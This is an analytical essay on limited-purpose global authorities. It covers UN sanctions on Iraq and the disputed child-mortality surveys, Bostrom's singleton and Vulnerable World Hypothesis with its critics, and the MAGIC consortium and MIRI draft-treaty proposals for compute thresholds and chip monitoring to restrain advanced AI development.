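The Council kept economic sanctions on Iraq to make it disarm. Resolution 687 exempted medicine and, with some paperwork, food. But Iraq had imported about 70 per cent of its food and paid for it by selling oil, which it could no longer do freely. In 1995 the Council approved a programme allowing some oil sales to pay for food and medicine, but it began only after long negotiations with the Iraqi government.

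For years the best-known measure of the harm from sanctions was a survey published in 1999 by Unicef, the UN children's agency. It seemed to show that children in the area under Saddam Hussein's control were dying at more than twice the rate of ten years earlier. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died if the progress of the 1980s had continued. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) compared this survey with others from before and after the American-led invasion of 2003.

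| Survey | Who collected the data | Deaths before age five per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|
| 1991, national | International researchers | 43 before 1991, then 128 in January–August 1991 |
| 1995, Baghdad | Iraqi government staff, for the UN food agency | 33 before the sanctions, then about 245 |
| 1999, centre and south | Iraqi government staff, with Unicef | 59 in 1990, 116 in 1991 and 142 by 1998 |
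| 2004, 2006 and 2011, national | Teams working after Saddam Hussein's fall | About 40 in 1995–2000 |

The three later surveys show a slight rise in child mortality around 1991 and no lasting surge. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government rigged the 1999 data to get the sanctions lifted, either during the interviews or when its staff entered the answers. The 1995 survey had already raised doubts, because mixed teams that re-interviewed the mothers could not confirm many of the reported deaths. In 2009 the UN quietly revised its own estimates.

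Mothers' memories are an imperfect source, and the organisers of the 2004 survey thought the first answers were so low that they interviewed every household again. Still, three surveys by different teams agree. *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, by the Geneva human rights group GICJ, rejects the correction. Earlier estimates also differed. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* cites one of 380,000 to 480,000 excess child deaths in 1991–98 and another of at most 68,000 in 1991–96.

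The correction removes the evidence for half a million deaths, but it does not show that the sanctions were harmless. An Iraqi health ministry analysis cited in *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* suggested that health funding fell by 90 per cent in the 1990s, and malnutrition among small children rose. War damage and Saddam Hussein's policies also contributed, and nobody has separated the causes precisely. Dyson and Cetorelli think the sanctions account for only a very small part of Iraq's troubles under Saddam. Evidence from other countries points to greater harm. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, a 2025 study, finds that sanctions damage health about as much as armed conflict does. The effects were strongest for unilateral, economic and American sanctions, so the study is a weaker guide to UN sanctions.

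### Who could end the sanctions

Resolution 687 set two tests for lifting the sanctions. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil, would end once the Council had approved a compensation fund and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. This test largely kept to the commission's narrow purpose. The ban on selling goods to Iraq depended on a wider review of its government's "policies and practices", which could cover almost anything.

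The sanctions could end only if the Security Council agreed, so the United States or Britain could keep them in place with a veto. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said her government did not accept that sanctions should end if Iraq met only its obligations on weapons. After that, Iraqi officials had less reason to expect anything in return for cooperating with the inspectors.

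The Council lifted most of the sanctions in May 2003, after American and British forces invaded Iraq and removed its government. Charles Duelfer, formerly the commission's deputy chairman, led the later stages of the weapons search that followed. He reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stocks in 1991 and had not resumed production. Iraq had destroyed them secretly and kept few records, so the inspectors could never prove that the weapons were gone.

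## Bostrom's singleton confined to preventing catastrophe

UN inspectors in Iraq were looking for only a few kinds of weapon, but their search took them into farms, universities and breweries. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has considered the far larger task of stopping anyone in the world from using any technology to wreck civilisation. A world authority with this task could leave most other matters to states, but it would need extraordinary power to carry it out.

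### What counts as a singleton

According to Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the single agency at the top of a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It can also control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

The agency could be a world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Bostrom even included a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another, which gives outsiders a reason to adopt it. Any of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which everyone would gain if everyone held back but each has a reason not to.

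The Atomic Development Authority would not have been a singleton, because it could not have defended its own plants. A limited-purpose authority has only the powers its members give it, whereas a singleton has supreme power from the start, so it can be limited to one job only if it, or whoever controls it, chooses to leave everything else alone.

### Where the minimal version comes from

The idea of a singleton that only prevents catastrophe is an interpretation of several passages Bostrom wrote over about fifteen years. He did not set it out as a plan.

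In the 2005 note, Bostrom wrote that a singleton could act "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as security, while people hardly noticed it. He was describing a superintelligent machine, not a committee of governments. He also warned against assuming that every singleton would have the faults of large human bureaucracies, including the tendency to expand their own powers, but this is less reassuring about an agency run by people.

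Bostrom describes a limited singleton most clearly in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he writes that a singleton could place "very strict limitations on its own exercise of power". It might only ensure that everyone respects certain international rules set by treaty, or libertarian principles. The World Health Organization had to accept the International Court of Justice's reading of its powers, but no court could enforce a singleton's limits on itself unless the singleton allowed it.

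The third passage, from 2019, concerns which powers a world institution would need to prevent technological disasters, and which it could do without.

Elsewhere Bostrom gave the singleton a much broader role. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argued that under certain conditions only a singleton that controlled human evolution could stop competition from gradually replacing human beings with efficient entities that feel nothing. His 2005 list of reasons for wanting a singleton also includes avoiding extreme inequality and a wasteful race to colonise space. In 2025 he proposed an investment model for governing advanced AI.

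### Black balls and the four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world cannot reliably solve coordination problems when countries' vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy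 civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom's main illustration is an imagined history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The planners of 1946 would have faced these "easy nukes" if the rumours about atomic energy from clay had been true.

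| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes": almost anyone can destroy a city | A few malicious people among the many who have the means | Policing that catches them before they act, in every country |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": whoever attacks first wins | A few powerful states that have strong reasons to attack | Global governance that binds states |
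| 2b | "Worse global warming": the climate reacts several times more strongly to carbon dioxide | Very many people, each doing slight harm | Global governance, with penalties after the fact |
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who make a mistake | More caution, if everyone who gets the technology is cautious |

Bostrom gives a real case of a mistake similar to Type 0. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. The fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

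### Why milder measures fall short

A world authority would be unnecessary if something less drastic could prevent catastrophe. Scientists could try to keep a dangerous discovery secret, but others would eventually make it too. In the easy-nukes story, the physicist who discovers the method has to explain the danger to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet, and so spreads the knowledge. Governments could restrict materials, but not ones as common as glass and batteries, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

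Changing people's motives would also do little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from type-1 technologies by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance how destructive such a technology will be. Suppose a million people would use it. Ruining civilisation might take all of them, if each could do only limited damage, or just one. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each power of ten between one and a million, then cutting the willing users to 500,000 helps only if it lies between 500,000 and a million. That range covers about 0.3 of the six powers of ten, or 5 per cent of the cases. If the number needed is known to be at least a thousand, the figure is 10 per cent.

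That leaves preventive policing within states and strong global governance. Bostrom thinks the two together would protect against most vulnerabilities, and that some vulnerabilities would require both.

### Banning a first-strike weapon

During the Cold War, each superpower knew that the other's submarines would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, one nuclear explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider area, and nobody can detect a missile launch. Whichever side struck first would destroy the other and survive relatively unscathed. Even a peaceful government might attack for fear that the other side would strike first.

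Once effective global governance exists, he says, the solution "becomes trivial". The authority orders every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and sends inspectors with whatever powers they need to stop anyone rebuilding them. Alternatively, it could keep its own nuclear weapons in case a state tried, an idea that Oppenheimer had rejected in 1946.

Bostrom's authority most resembles the earlier ones in this example. Only states could make the weapons, so inspectors would visit military bases, laboratories and enrichment plants, and most citizens would never meet one. But even here, it would be hard to limit the authority to nuclear weapons. In a footnote, Bostrom accepts that total nuclear disarmament might also require rules about conventional forces and other matters. A country that relies on nuclear weapons to deter a neighbour with a much larger army would want limits on that army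 first.

The solution is trivial only because Bostrom assumes the difficult part, an authority that states obey. The International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its obligations in 2025 and could do little about it.

### Watching everyone to stop a pandemic

Suppose five semi-skilled people working for a year could make a germ that would kill billions if released once. Bostrom thinks some group in the present world would probably succeed within a few years. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

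If the ingredients were easy to obtain, inspecting laboratories would not be enough. States would have to watch their citizens closely enough to catch anyone who began preparing an attack. One state's failure would endanger all the others, so every state would have to do it. Bostrom writes that a country that refused because its constitution protects privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community", even if it was otherwise well governed. He compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

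Bostrom describes a surveillance system in a story called "High-tech Panopticon", named after the prison designed so that a single guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload everything for AI to analyse. If the software detects something suspicious, it alerts a "freedom officer", who watches the video and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people monitor the officers. Bostrom gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of the ways a government could use it.

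The authority would enforce one rule, that nobody may make this germ. The Atomic Development Authority's remit was much longer, yet it would have interfered with far fewer people. How much a remit interferes with people's lives depends more on how many people could carry out the activities it lists than on how many activities there are.

Bostrom also lists milder measures for biology. Governments could vet staff in certain laboratories and license amateurs. They could also require customers to order DNA from a few closely monitored companies, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. This resembles the leasing of nuclear fuel in the 1946 scheme. He suggests starting with these partial measures, but warns that they protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while. They work while a dangerous step still needs scarce equipment or rare skills.

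### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person fell to around US$140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He does not predict that the cost will fall that far, and he does not break down the figure, which comes to 38 cents a day for the tag, data, computing and officers.

The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2019, so the total cost would have been nearly $1.1 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world output, which was roughly $88 trillion at market exchange rates. Adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries raises output to around $135 trillion and reduces the share to 0.8 per cent, in which case his claim holds. The difference is too small to affect his point that the sum is affordable.

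The average of $140 per person would be more than 14 per cent of output in a country that produces less than $1,000 per person a year. Richer countries would have to pay for poorer ones every year, because a gap anywhere would defeat the purpose. An authority responsible only for preventing pandemics would therefore need a reliable way to raise money from its members, and taxation is one of the powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton.

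Bostrom also expects the system to pay for itself because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. But these savings come from using the system for something other than preventing catastrophe. If governments used the tags only against deadly germs, they would bear the full cost, so they would have a financial reason to let the police use the recordings to solve burglaries.

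### How far Bostrom's argument goes

Bostrom limits the powers that his hypothesis can justify. Policing needs to suppress only acts that nearly everyone condemns, and world institutions need to settle only disputes that would devastate civilisation if left unsettled. These institutions would have to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate potential black balls and manage the worst environmental problems. Their powers "need not include" making states cooperate on many other issues.

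Confining the singleton to preventing catastrophe describes the scope of Bostrom's argument but puts no legal limit on the institution. An agency that can prevent a war between great powers has to be stronger than each of them, or able to call on those who are, and it would still have that strength on matters of trade or religion. Bostrom does not explain what would keep the agency from using it there.

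In the same sentence, he adds that the capacity need not work through "only fully legitimate means". Under the hypothesis, it would be enough in theory for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Such a superpower would meet the need Bostrom describes, but it would have no founding treaty or remit and so would not be a limited-purpose authority.

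Bostrom says the hypothesis gives a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He leaves open whether other considerations outweigh it, so he doesn't recommend these measures overall. Readers who think he advocates worldwide surveillance can cite his summary for policymakers, which says that civilisation would need it to have a general defence against inventions that let individuals kill on a vast scale. But this is a claim about what such a defence would require, and a reader may accept it and still decide that the surveillance would be worse than going without the defence.

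Bostrom argues for acting before a black ball appears because international agreements can take decades, while a biologist's paper could give the world only days or hours of warning. The superpowers failed to get rid of their nuclear weapons even though both sides accepted that the danger was real. Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government might switch it on.

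### A single point of failure

Bostrom acknowledged the dangers of a singleton from the beginning. In the 2005 note he wrote that when a state goes bad, other states can limit the damage by overtaking it economically, invading it, taking in the people who leave or serving as an example to reformers. None of this is possible if the whole world goes bad under a single agency, because then, he wrote, "All the eggs are in one basket." He added that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanently stable, and that trying to create one by force could itself be dangerous.

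In his 2019 paper, Bostrom warns that a world government could be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative, and political progress could end. Such a distant government might also seem less legitimate and drift away from the public interest. Surveillance could help despots stay in power and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. Even without persecution, people who knew everything was recorded might become bland and cautious.

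Kant had expected a single world power to decay into anarchy. Bostrom's worry is that modern technology could prevent the decay.

Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" as a partial remedy. Several independent parties would have to consent before the surveillance system could operate, and officials would see only the information they needed. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might pre-empt a much worse one built in a panic. It might, but an existing system could also make it easier for a panicking government to go further. He doesn't claim to know how likely his safeguards are to work.

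A narrow remit does not remove this danger, because the agency is a single point of failure as long as nothing can match its strength. The remit might make the agency less attractive to capture, since a faction would gain little from controlling an agency that could act only against germs. But this holds only if the agency is unable to do anything else.

### Whether the world is vulnerable

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the American economist Robin Hanson replied to an earlier draft of Bostrom's paper. He objected that Bostrom had looked for overlooked benefits of stronger governance but had said little about its costs, on the grounds that they were well known. Hanson argued that many of the benefits are well known too, so anyone looking for new benefits should also look for new costs.

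He also doubted the popular claim that technology keeps making it easier for small groups to do great harm. He had not seen a data series that showed it, whether for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking. He later added a comment from Bostrom's Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of weapon lethality. The index rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

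This is good evidence against people who say the danger is already rising, but weaker evidence against Bostrom, who is concerned with a discovery that might come without any trend leading up to it. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023), by the physicist Michael Nielsen, illustrates the point with an imaginary planet where nobody has ever seen a fire. Its air is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium with a thin protective coat of oxide. When chemists there learn to make a little oxygen and a hot spark, they can set the ground alight, because magnesium burns even in carbon dioxide. A graph of the planet's fire damage would stay at zero until the last day. Nielsen says he has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry.

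Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make extinction nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or governance. He regards the two as ends of a range, and complains that many technologists assume the friendly hypothesis without arguing for it. He also notes that nobody can test Bostrom's hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology that might ever exist.

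Hanson's warning that "bad cases make bad law" is therefore the harder objection for Bostrom to answer. A permanent world tyranny is also an unlikely and extreme outcome, and nobody has a reliable way to weigh it against an invention that may not exist. Hanson advises improving governance first, so that people can get more of its benefits with fewer drawbacks.

### Whether surveillance would be needed or trusted

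Another reply, Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, accepts for the sake of argument that black balls exist but still rejects worldwide surveillance. Tabarrok argues that surveillance is unnecessary because excellent vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could also stop an engineered pandemic. He would rather speed up technology so that defenses arrive sooner.

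The first point is partly a dispute about definitions. If a good mask stops the germ, the germ does not devastate civilisation by default and so is not a type-1 black ball. Nobody knows how many real inventions would have no affordable defence, which is the more useful question. The advice to speed up has a more practical weakness. Attackers need to use a germ only once, while a vaccine has to reach billions of people, so discovering both at the same time would not make people safe.

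Tabarrok is more persuasive when he argues that surveillance is not sufficient. A state that can prevent a pandemic may not bother, since it can stay rich and powerful anyway, and it might even create a pandemic itself. He compares this with farm subsidies, which nearly every government still pays, despite centuries of criticism from economists, because a small, active group benefits. Bostrom can reply that "effective" governance means governance that does its job. But then he needs to explain how to get such governance, and a narrow remit doesn't help, because an agency with only one task can still neglect it.

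Nielsen calls Bostrom's remedy "an extreme solution" and doubts that its benefits would outweigh its harms unless a catastrophic technology were both highly likely and imminent. He would rather find ways for liberal societies to develop protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. Bostrom also supports this, but he thinks that if destroying things remains easier than protecting them, it will only delay a catastrophe. Nielsen adds that neither of them has worked out how to make protection profitable, and suggests taxing technologies that harm third parties, which national governments could do without a singleton.

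Unlike many critics, Nielsen also asks whether people could design surveillance that leaves them at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance", meaning surveillance with very strong guarantees, backed by mathematical proofs where possible. He is struck by how little harm Apple, Google and the American intelligence services seem to have done with far more information than the Stasi, the East German secret police, had. The comparison doesn't prove much, since he concedes that Apple has no power of life and death over its customers.

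Bostrom more usefully observes that governments have built most surveillance systems with little outside oversight, without sharing the work among people with different motives, and without effective competition. He finds this encouraging because it leaves much room for improvement. National governments could try all three remedies. A world agency could divide the work among rival teams, but it would have no competitor, and its outside overseers would need some power that the agency could not take away.

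## MAGIC and the draft treaty against superintelligence

Bostrom's agency would have to watch for any invention that might ruin civilisation, including ones nobody has imagined yet. Two recent plans are limited to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the economically useful intellectual work people do, and superintelligence, which would far surpass people at all of it. One plan would allow only a single international laboratory to build advanced AI, and the other would ban everyone from building it.

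Both plans measure AI development by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well. The biggest training runs use more than 10²⁵ operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. A compute threshold is a limit on that count, above which a run needs permission or is illegal. Both plans suggest banning runs above 10²⁴ operations.

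### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a treaty organisation that would be the only body in the world with the right to develop advanced AI. They thought a model might become dangerous during training, so it would be too late to have auditors test finished models, as some other proposals at the time suggested. They argued that somebody had to be able to stop a training run, and concluded that this required a monopoly.

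Member governments would order cloud-computing companies, which rent machines to most AI developers, to refuse any run above the limit. The authors expected this to be easy because the companies already measure how much computing each customer uses. It would be harder with Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI and so would be policing themselves. Members would eventually track AI chips too, and ban their export to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

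MAGIC's own researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. They would look for designs whose workings people can understand and whose limits they can prove, and would build stronger systems only once they had succeeded. The paper acknowledges that there is little evidence for such designs so far, and that safer designs would probably perform worse. Competing companies would therefore not choose them, which is one reason the paper proposes a monopoly.

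Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to be one of the most secure places on Earth, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its computers would not be connected to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, risk prison for leaks and promise not to do similar work after leaving. The secrecy would also protect the moratorium. If MAGIC's researchers found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model, anyone who obtained the method could use it to make a large model much stronger. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them, even with scientists from member countries.

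Any country could join, and all members would share the benefits. The first benefits would be scientific discoveries from narrow AI systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Sharing discoveries costs almost nothing. Later, general systems might automate a large part of the economy, and members would then have to divide the profits. The authors call for an equitable division but give no formula. They also expect to admit only a few carefully chosen people to the most sensitive research, so a small country would give up its right to build advanced AI in exchange for benefits that other people control. They propose no voting rules, but a later plan adds weighted votes.

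The benefits would also give MAGIC something to withhold from a government that cheated.

Hausenloy and colleagues promised that narrow AI, such as software that reads medical scans or detects fraud, could carry on as before. But a compute threshold applies regardless of a model's purpose, which they present as an advantage because the rule would still work if developers changed their designs. The promise therefore holds only while narrow models stay well below the limit.

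They also said they were not addressing whether governments would agree to any of this, or what laws a ban would need. They only suggested that the United States and a few other countries could impose national moratoria and later turn them into a treaty. Miotti has since worked further on the ban. *Taking control* (2023), which he co-wrote, combines MAGIC with a worldwide compute cap, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) followed a month later with draft treaty text. In 2024 ControlAI, the campaign group he leads, called for a twenty-year ban on superintelligence.

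### A ban on everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, expects that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Its governance team has written the fullest draft of a ban on superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reject an international laboratory for now because nobody knows how to make such a system share human values. They suggest that a globally monitored AI project might be one of the conditions for ending the ban, possibly decades later. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, and the conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July keep the same limits.

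The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³. No treaty can get back the copies of many strong models that people already have, but it might stop people from improving them substantially. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴, so the draft would forbid something many companies had already done, though people could keep using existing models.

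### Finding and watching the chips

The draft treaty would control training by controlling chips, because chips are easier to find than software. It measures computing power in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip designed for AI. Within 120 days, each member would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory might have, cost about $500,000 in 2025. The owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Members would need approval from the treaty's technical body before moving chips, and could destroy them only under supervision.

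New chips would be fairly easy to track because the supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs to print the finest circuits. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips are doing, since the draft allows members to run old models but not to train big new ones. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so inspectors could connect them with slow cables to hinder training. They could also measure power use and repeat some of a site's declared work to see whether the results match. If these methods gave too little assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

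Existing chips are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can find a site with 100,000 H100s easily and one with 10,000 fairly easily, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult. They estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The treaty's limit of 16 is therefore well below the size they think agencies can reliably detect. For sites too small to detect reliably, the treaty would depend on sales records, police work and informers.

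An undeclared cluster would be proof of a violation, as a secret mine would have been under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, but inspectors would have to determine whether a declared cluster was doing legal or illegal work.

### Two governments in charge

The draft would create an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. Other countries could join the treaty, and the council could invite some to its discussions or add them as council members, but treaty members outside the council would have no vote. They could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore these, and any amendment it adopted would bind them all. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement as practical because the two countries lead the field and fewer members can decide faster.

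A French company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations, for example, would have to hand over its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing at the site before it began. The technical body, which would run the treaty day to day, could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the results worried it.

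The United States and China would not face the same control as other countries. If the United States suspected a secret laboratory in China, a surprise inspection would need the agreement of the council, which includes China. Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of veto in 1946. The draft treaty compensates by letting each government use its own spies and satellites and by giving both all the technical body's information.

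Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, could hardly sign a treaty as a state over China's objections. The drafters suggest that it instead declare itself bound by the rules and admit inspectors, as it already does at its nuclear plants.

Countries that stayed out would get no AI chips or chip-making machines unless the treaty's authorities made an exception. Members would also need permission to sell them other advanced chips, including the processors in ordinary phones. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and air strikes. Except in an emergency, it should first try sanctions or the UN Security Council. Its strikes would have to be proportionate and end once the danger had passed. The council would review each action afterwards, but either government could block a finding against itself.

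The draft treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A non-member that trained a translation model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore become a target under rules it had never accepted. Scher and colleagues justify this with the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks, and it is a stretch to call a training run one. Abecassis has since described the arrangement as a defensive military coalition, which fits how it would treat outsiders.

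A member could leave on twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines. The drafters wanted to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They accept that a government determined to leave might not hand over its chips, so a former member would remain open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

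### Why a fixed threshold stops working

The consultants of 1946 knew that their line between dangerous and safe atomic work might shift. The right compute threshold changes every year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation.

Suppose training a model able to help someone design a deadly virus takes 10²⁵ operations today, and the legal limit is 10²⁴. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same model needs 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two and 3.7 × 10²³ after three. Shortly after two years, anyone may legally train it, even though the limit has not changed.

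The authority can prevent this by cutting the limit to a third each year. After four years it would fall from 10²⁴ to about 1.2 × 10²². By then the limit would apply to universities and to companies with modest budgets, including some that only want a narrow model for finding drugs or inspecting crops.

The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall as well. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so training an illegal model on a legal, unmonitored cluster would be slow. After four years of threefold annual gains in training efficiency, the same cluster could train a model equal to today's 10²⁴ model in nine days. Restoring the two-year delay would mean cutting the limit from 16 H100s to a fifth of one. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would by then cover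 ordinary household machines. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

The drafters use a threefold yearly reduction in the computing needed to match a given level of performance. The figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the study's range as roughly two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that matched earlier ones with less computing. It found reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10 times a year, but calls the method "quite unreliable".

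MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the gain at 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Unlike Ho and colleagues' estimate, this one includes post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its main run. A commenter on the LessWrong version considered it an overestimate. It is still relevant to a treaty because it concerns how little compute latecomers need to match existing abilities.

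The table shows how long the limits in the example would last at each rate. The last column uses MIRI's range for home computers.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Source of the rate | Time until a 10²⁵ run fits under 10²⁴ | Time until the 16-chip limit would have to reach home computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 3.3 years | 5.6 to 7.3 years |
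| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, used in the draft treaty | 2.1 years | 3.5 to 4.6 years |
| 6 times | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.3 years | 2.2 to 2.8 years |
| 10 times | Median in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1 year | 1.7 to 2.2 years |
| 60 times | High end of MIRI's estimate | 7 months | 11 to 15 months |

According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, changing some of the statistical assumptions behind these estimates could alter them by nearly a factor of ten. A treaty therefore cannot set a reliable schedule of cuts in advance.

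All these rates come from years when companies were also using much more computing, about five times more each year for the largest models. A ban would stop that growth, and progress in efficiency might slow with it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help mainly in large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that some other inventions also help little, or even do harm, until they are used at large scale. If this is right, a ban would last longer than the table suggests. But the evidence rests partly on extrapolation, and it would be risky to set a limit that is safe only if progress slows.

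Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery under the treaty could make its limit useless before anyone measured the change.

The threshold also counts only the computing used in training. Newer models do better when they spend more computing on each answer, and the drafters acknowledge that this weakens their plan. In August 2025 they judged that existing models could not obviously do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors would not need to examine how people used them. Models have since improved a great deal. The drafters warned that once a model could do much of the work of AI research, the authority would have to control its use, which would be much more invasive.

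### Who may lower the limit

Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that MAGIC should lower the threshold over time as methods improve, but they did not say who would decide each change. A treaty could leave the decision to national governments, since they would enforce the limit, but they might take years to agree on a number that needs to fall annually. MAGIC could decide faster, but it would have a conflict of interest, because each cut would reserve for MAGIC work that companies and universities had been allowed to do. MAGIC would also have the best evidence on whether a cut was necessary.

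The body that proposes cuts under MIRI's draft would have no such interest, because it would not develop AI. It would test models trained below the limit to see what they could do, and then propose a new limit, which either the United States or China could veto. In an emergency its director-general could change the limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

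These rules protect members against an authority that keeps enlarging its remit. But as methods improve, the same threshold allows more capable AI, so the treaty weakens unless members lower the threshold. The drafters say that the need for consensus protects the treaty from pressure to weaken it. Consensus does make the threshold hard to raise, but a government that wanted more AI could veto every cut and wait.

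### Controlling research

The authority could slow the erosion of its limit by stopping research into more efficient methods. But under MAGIC, as Hausenloy and colleagues propose it, strict secrecy would apply only to the consortium's own scientists. People outside could still invent more efficient methods using small models, and the limit would have to fall as fast as those methods improved.

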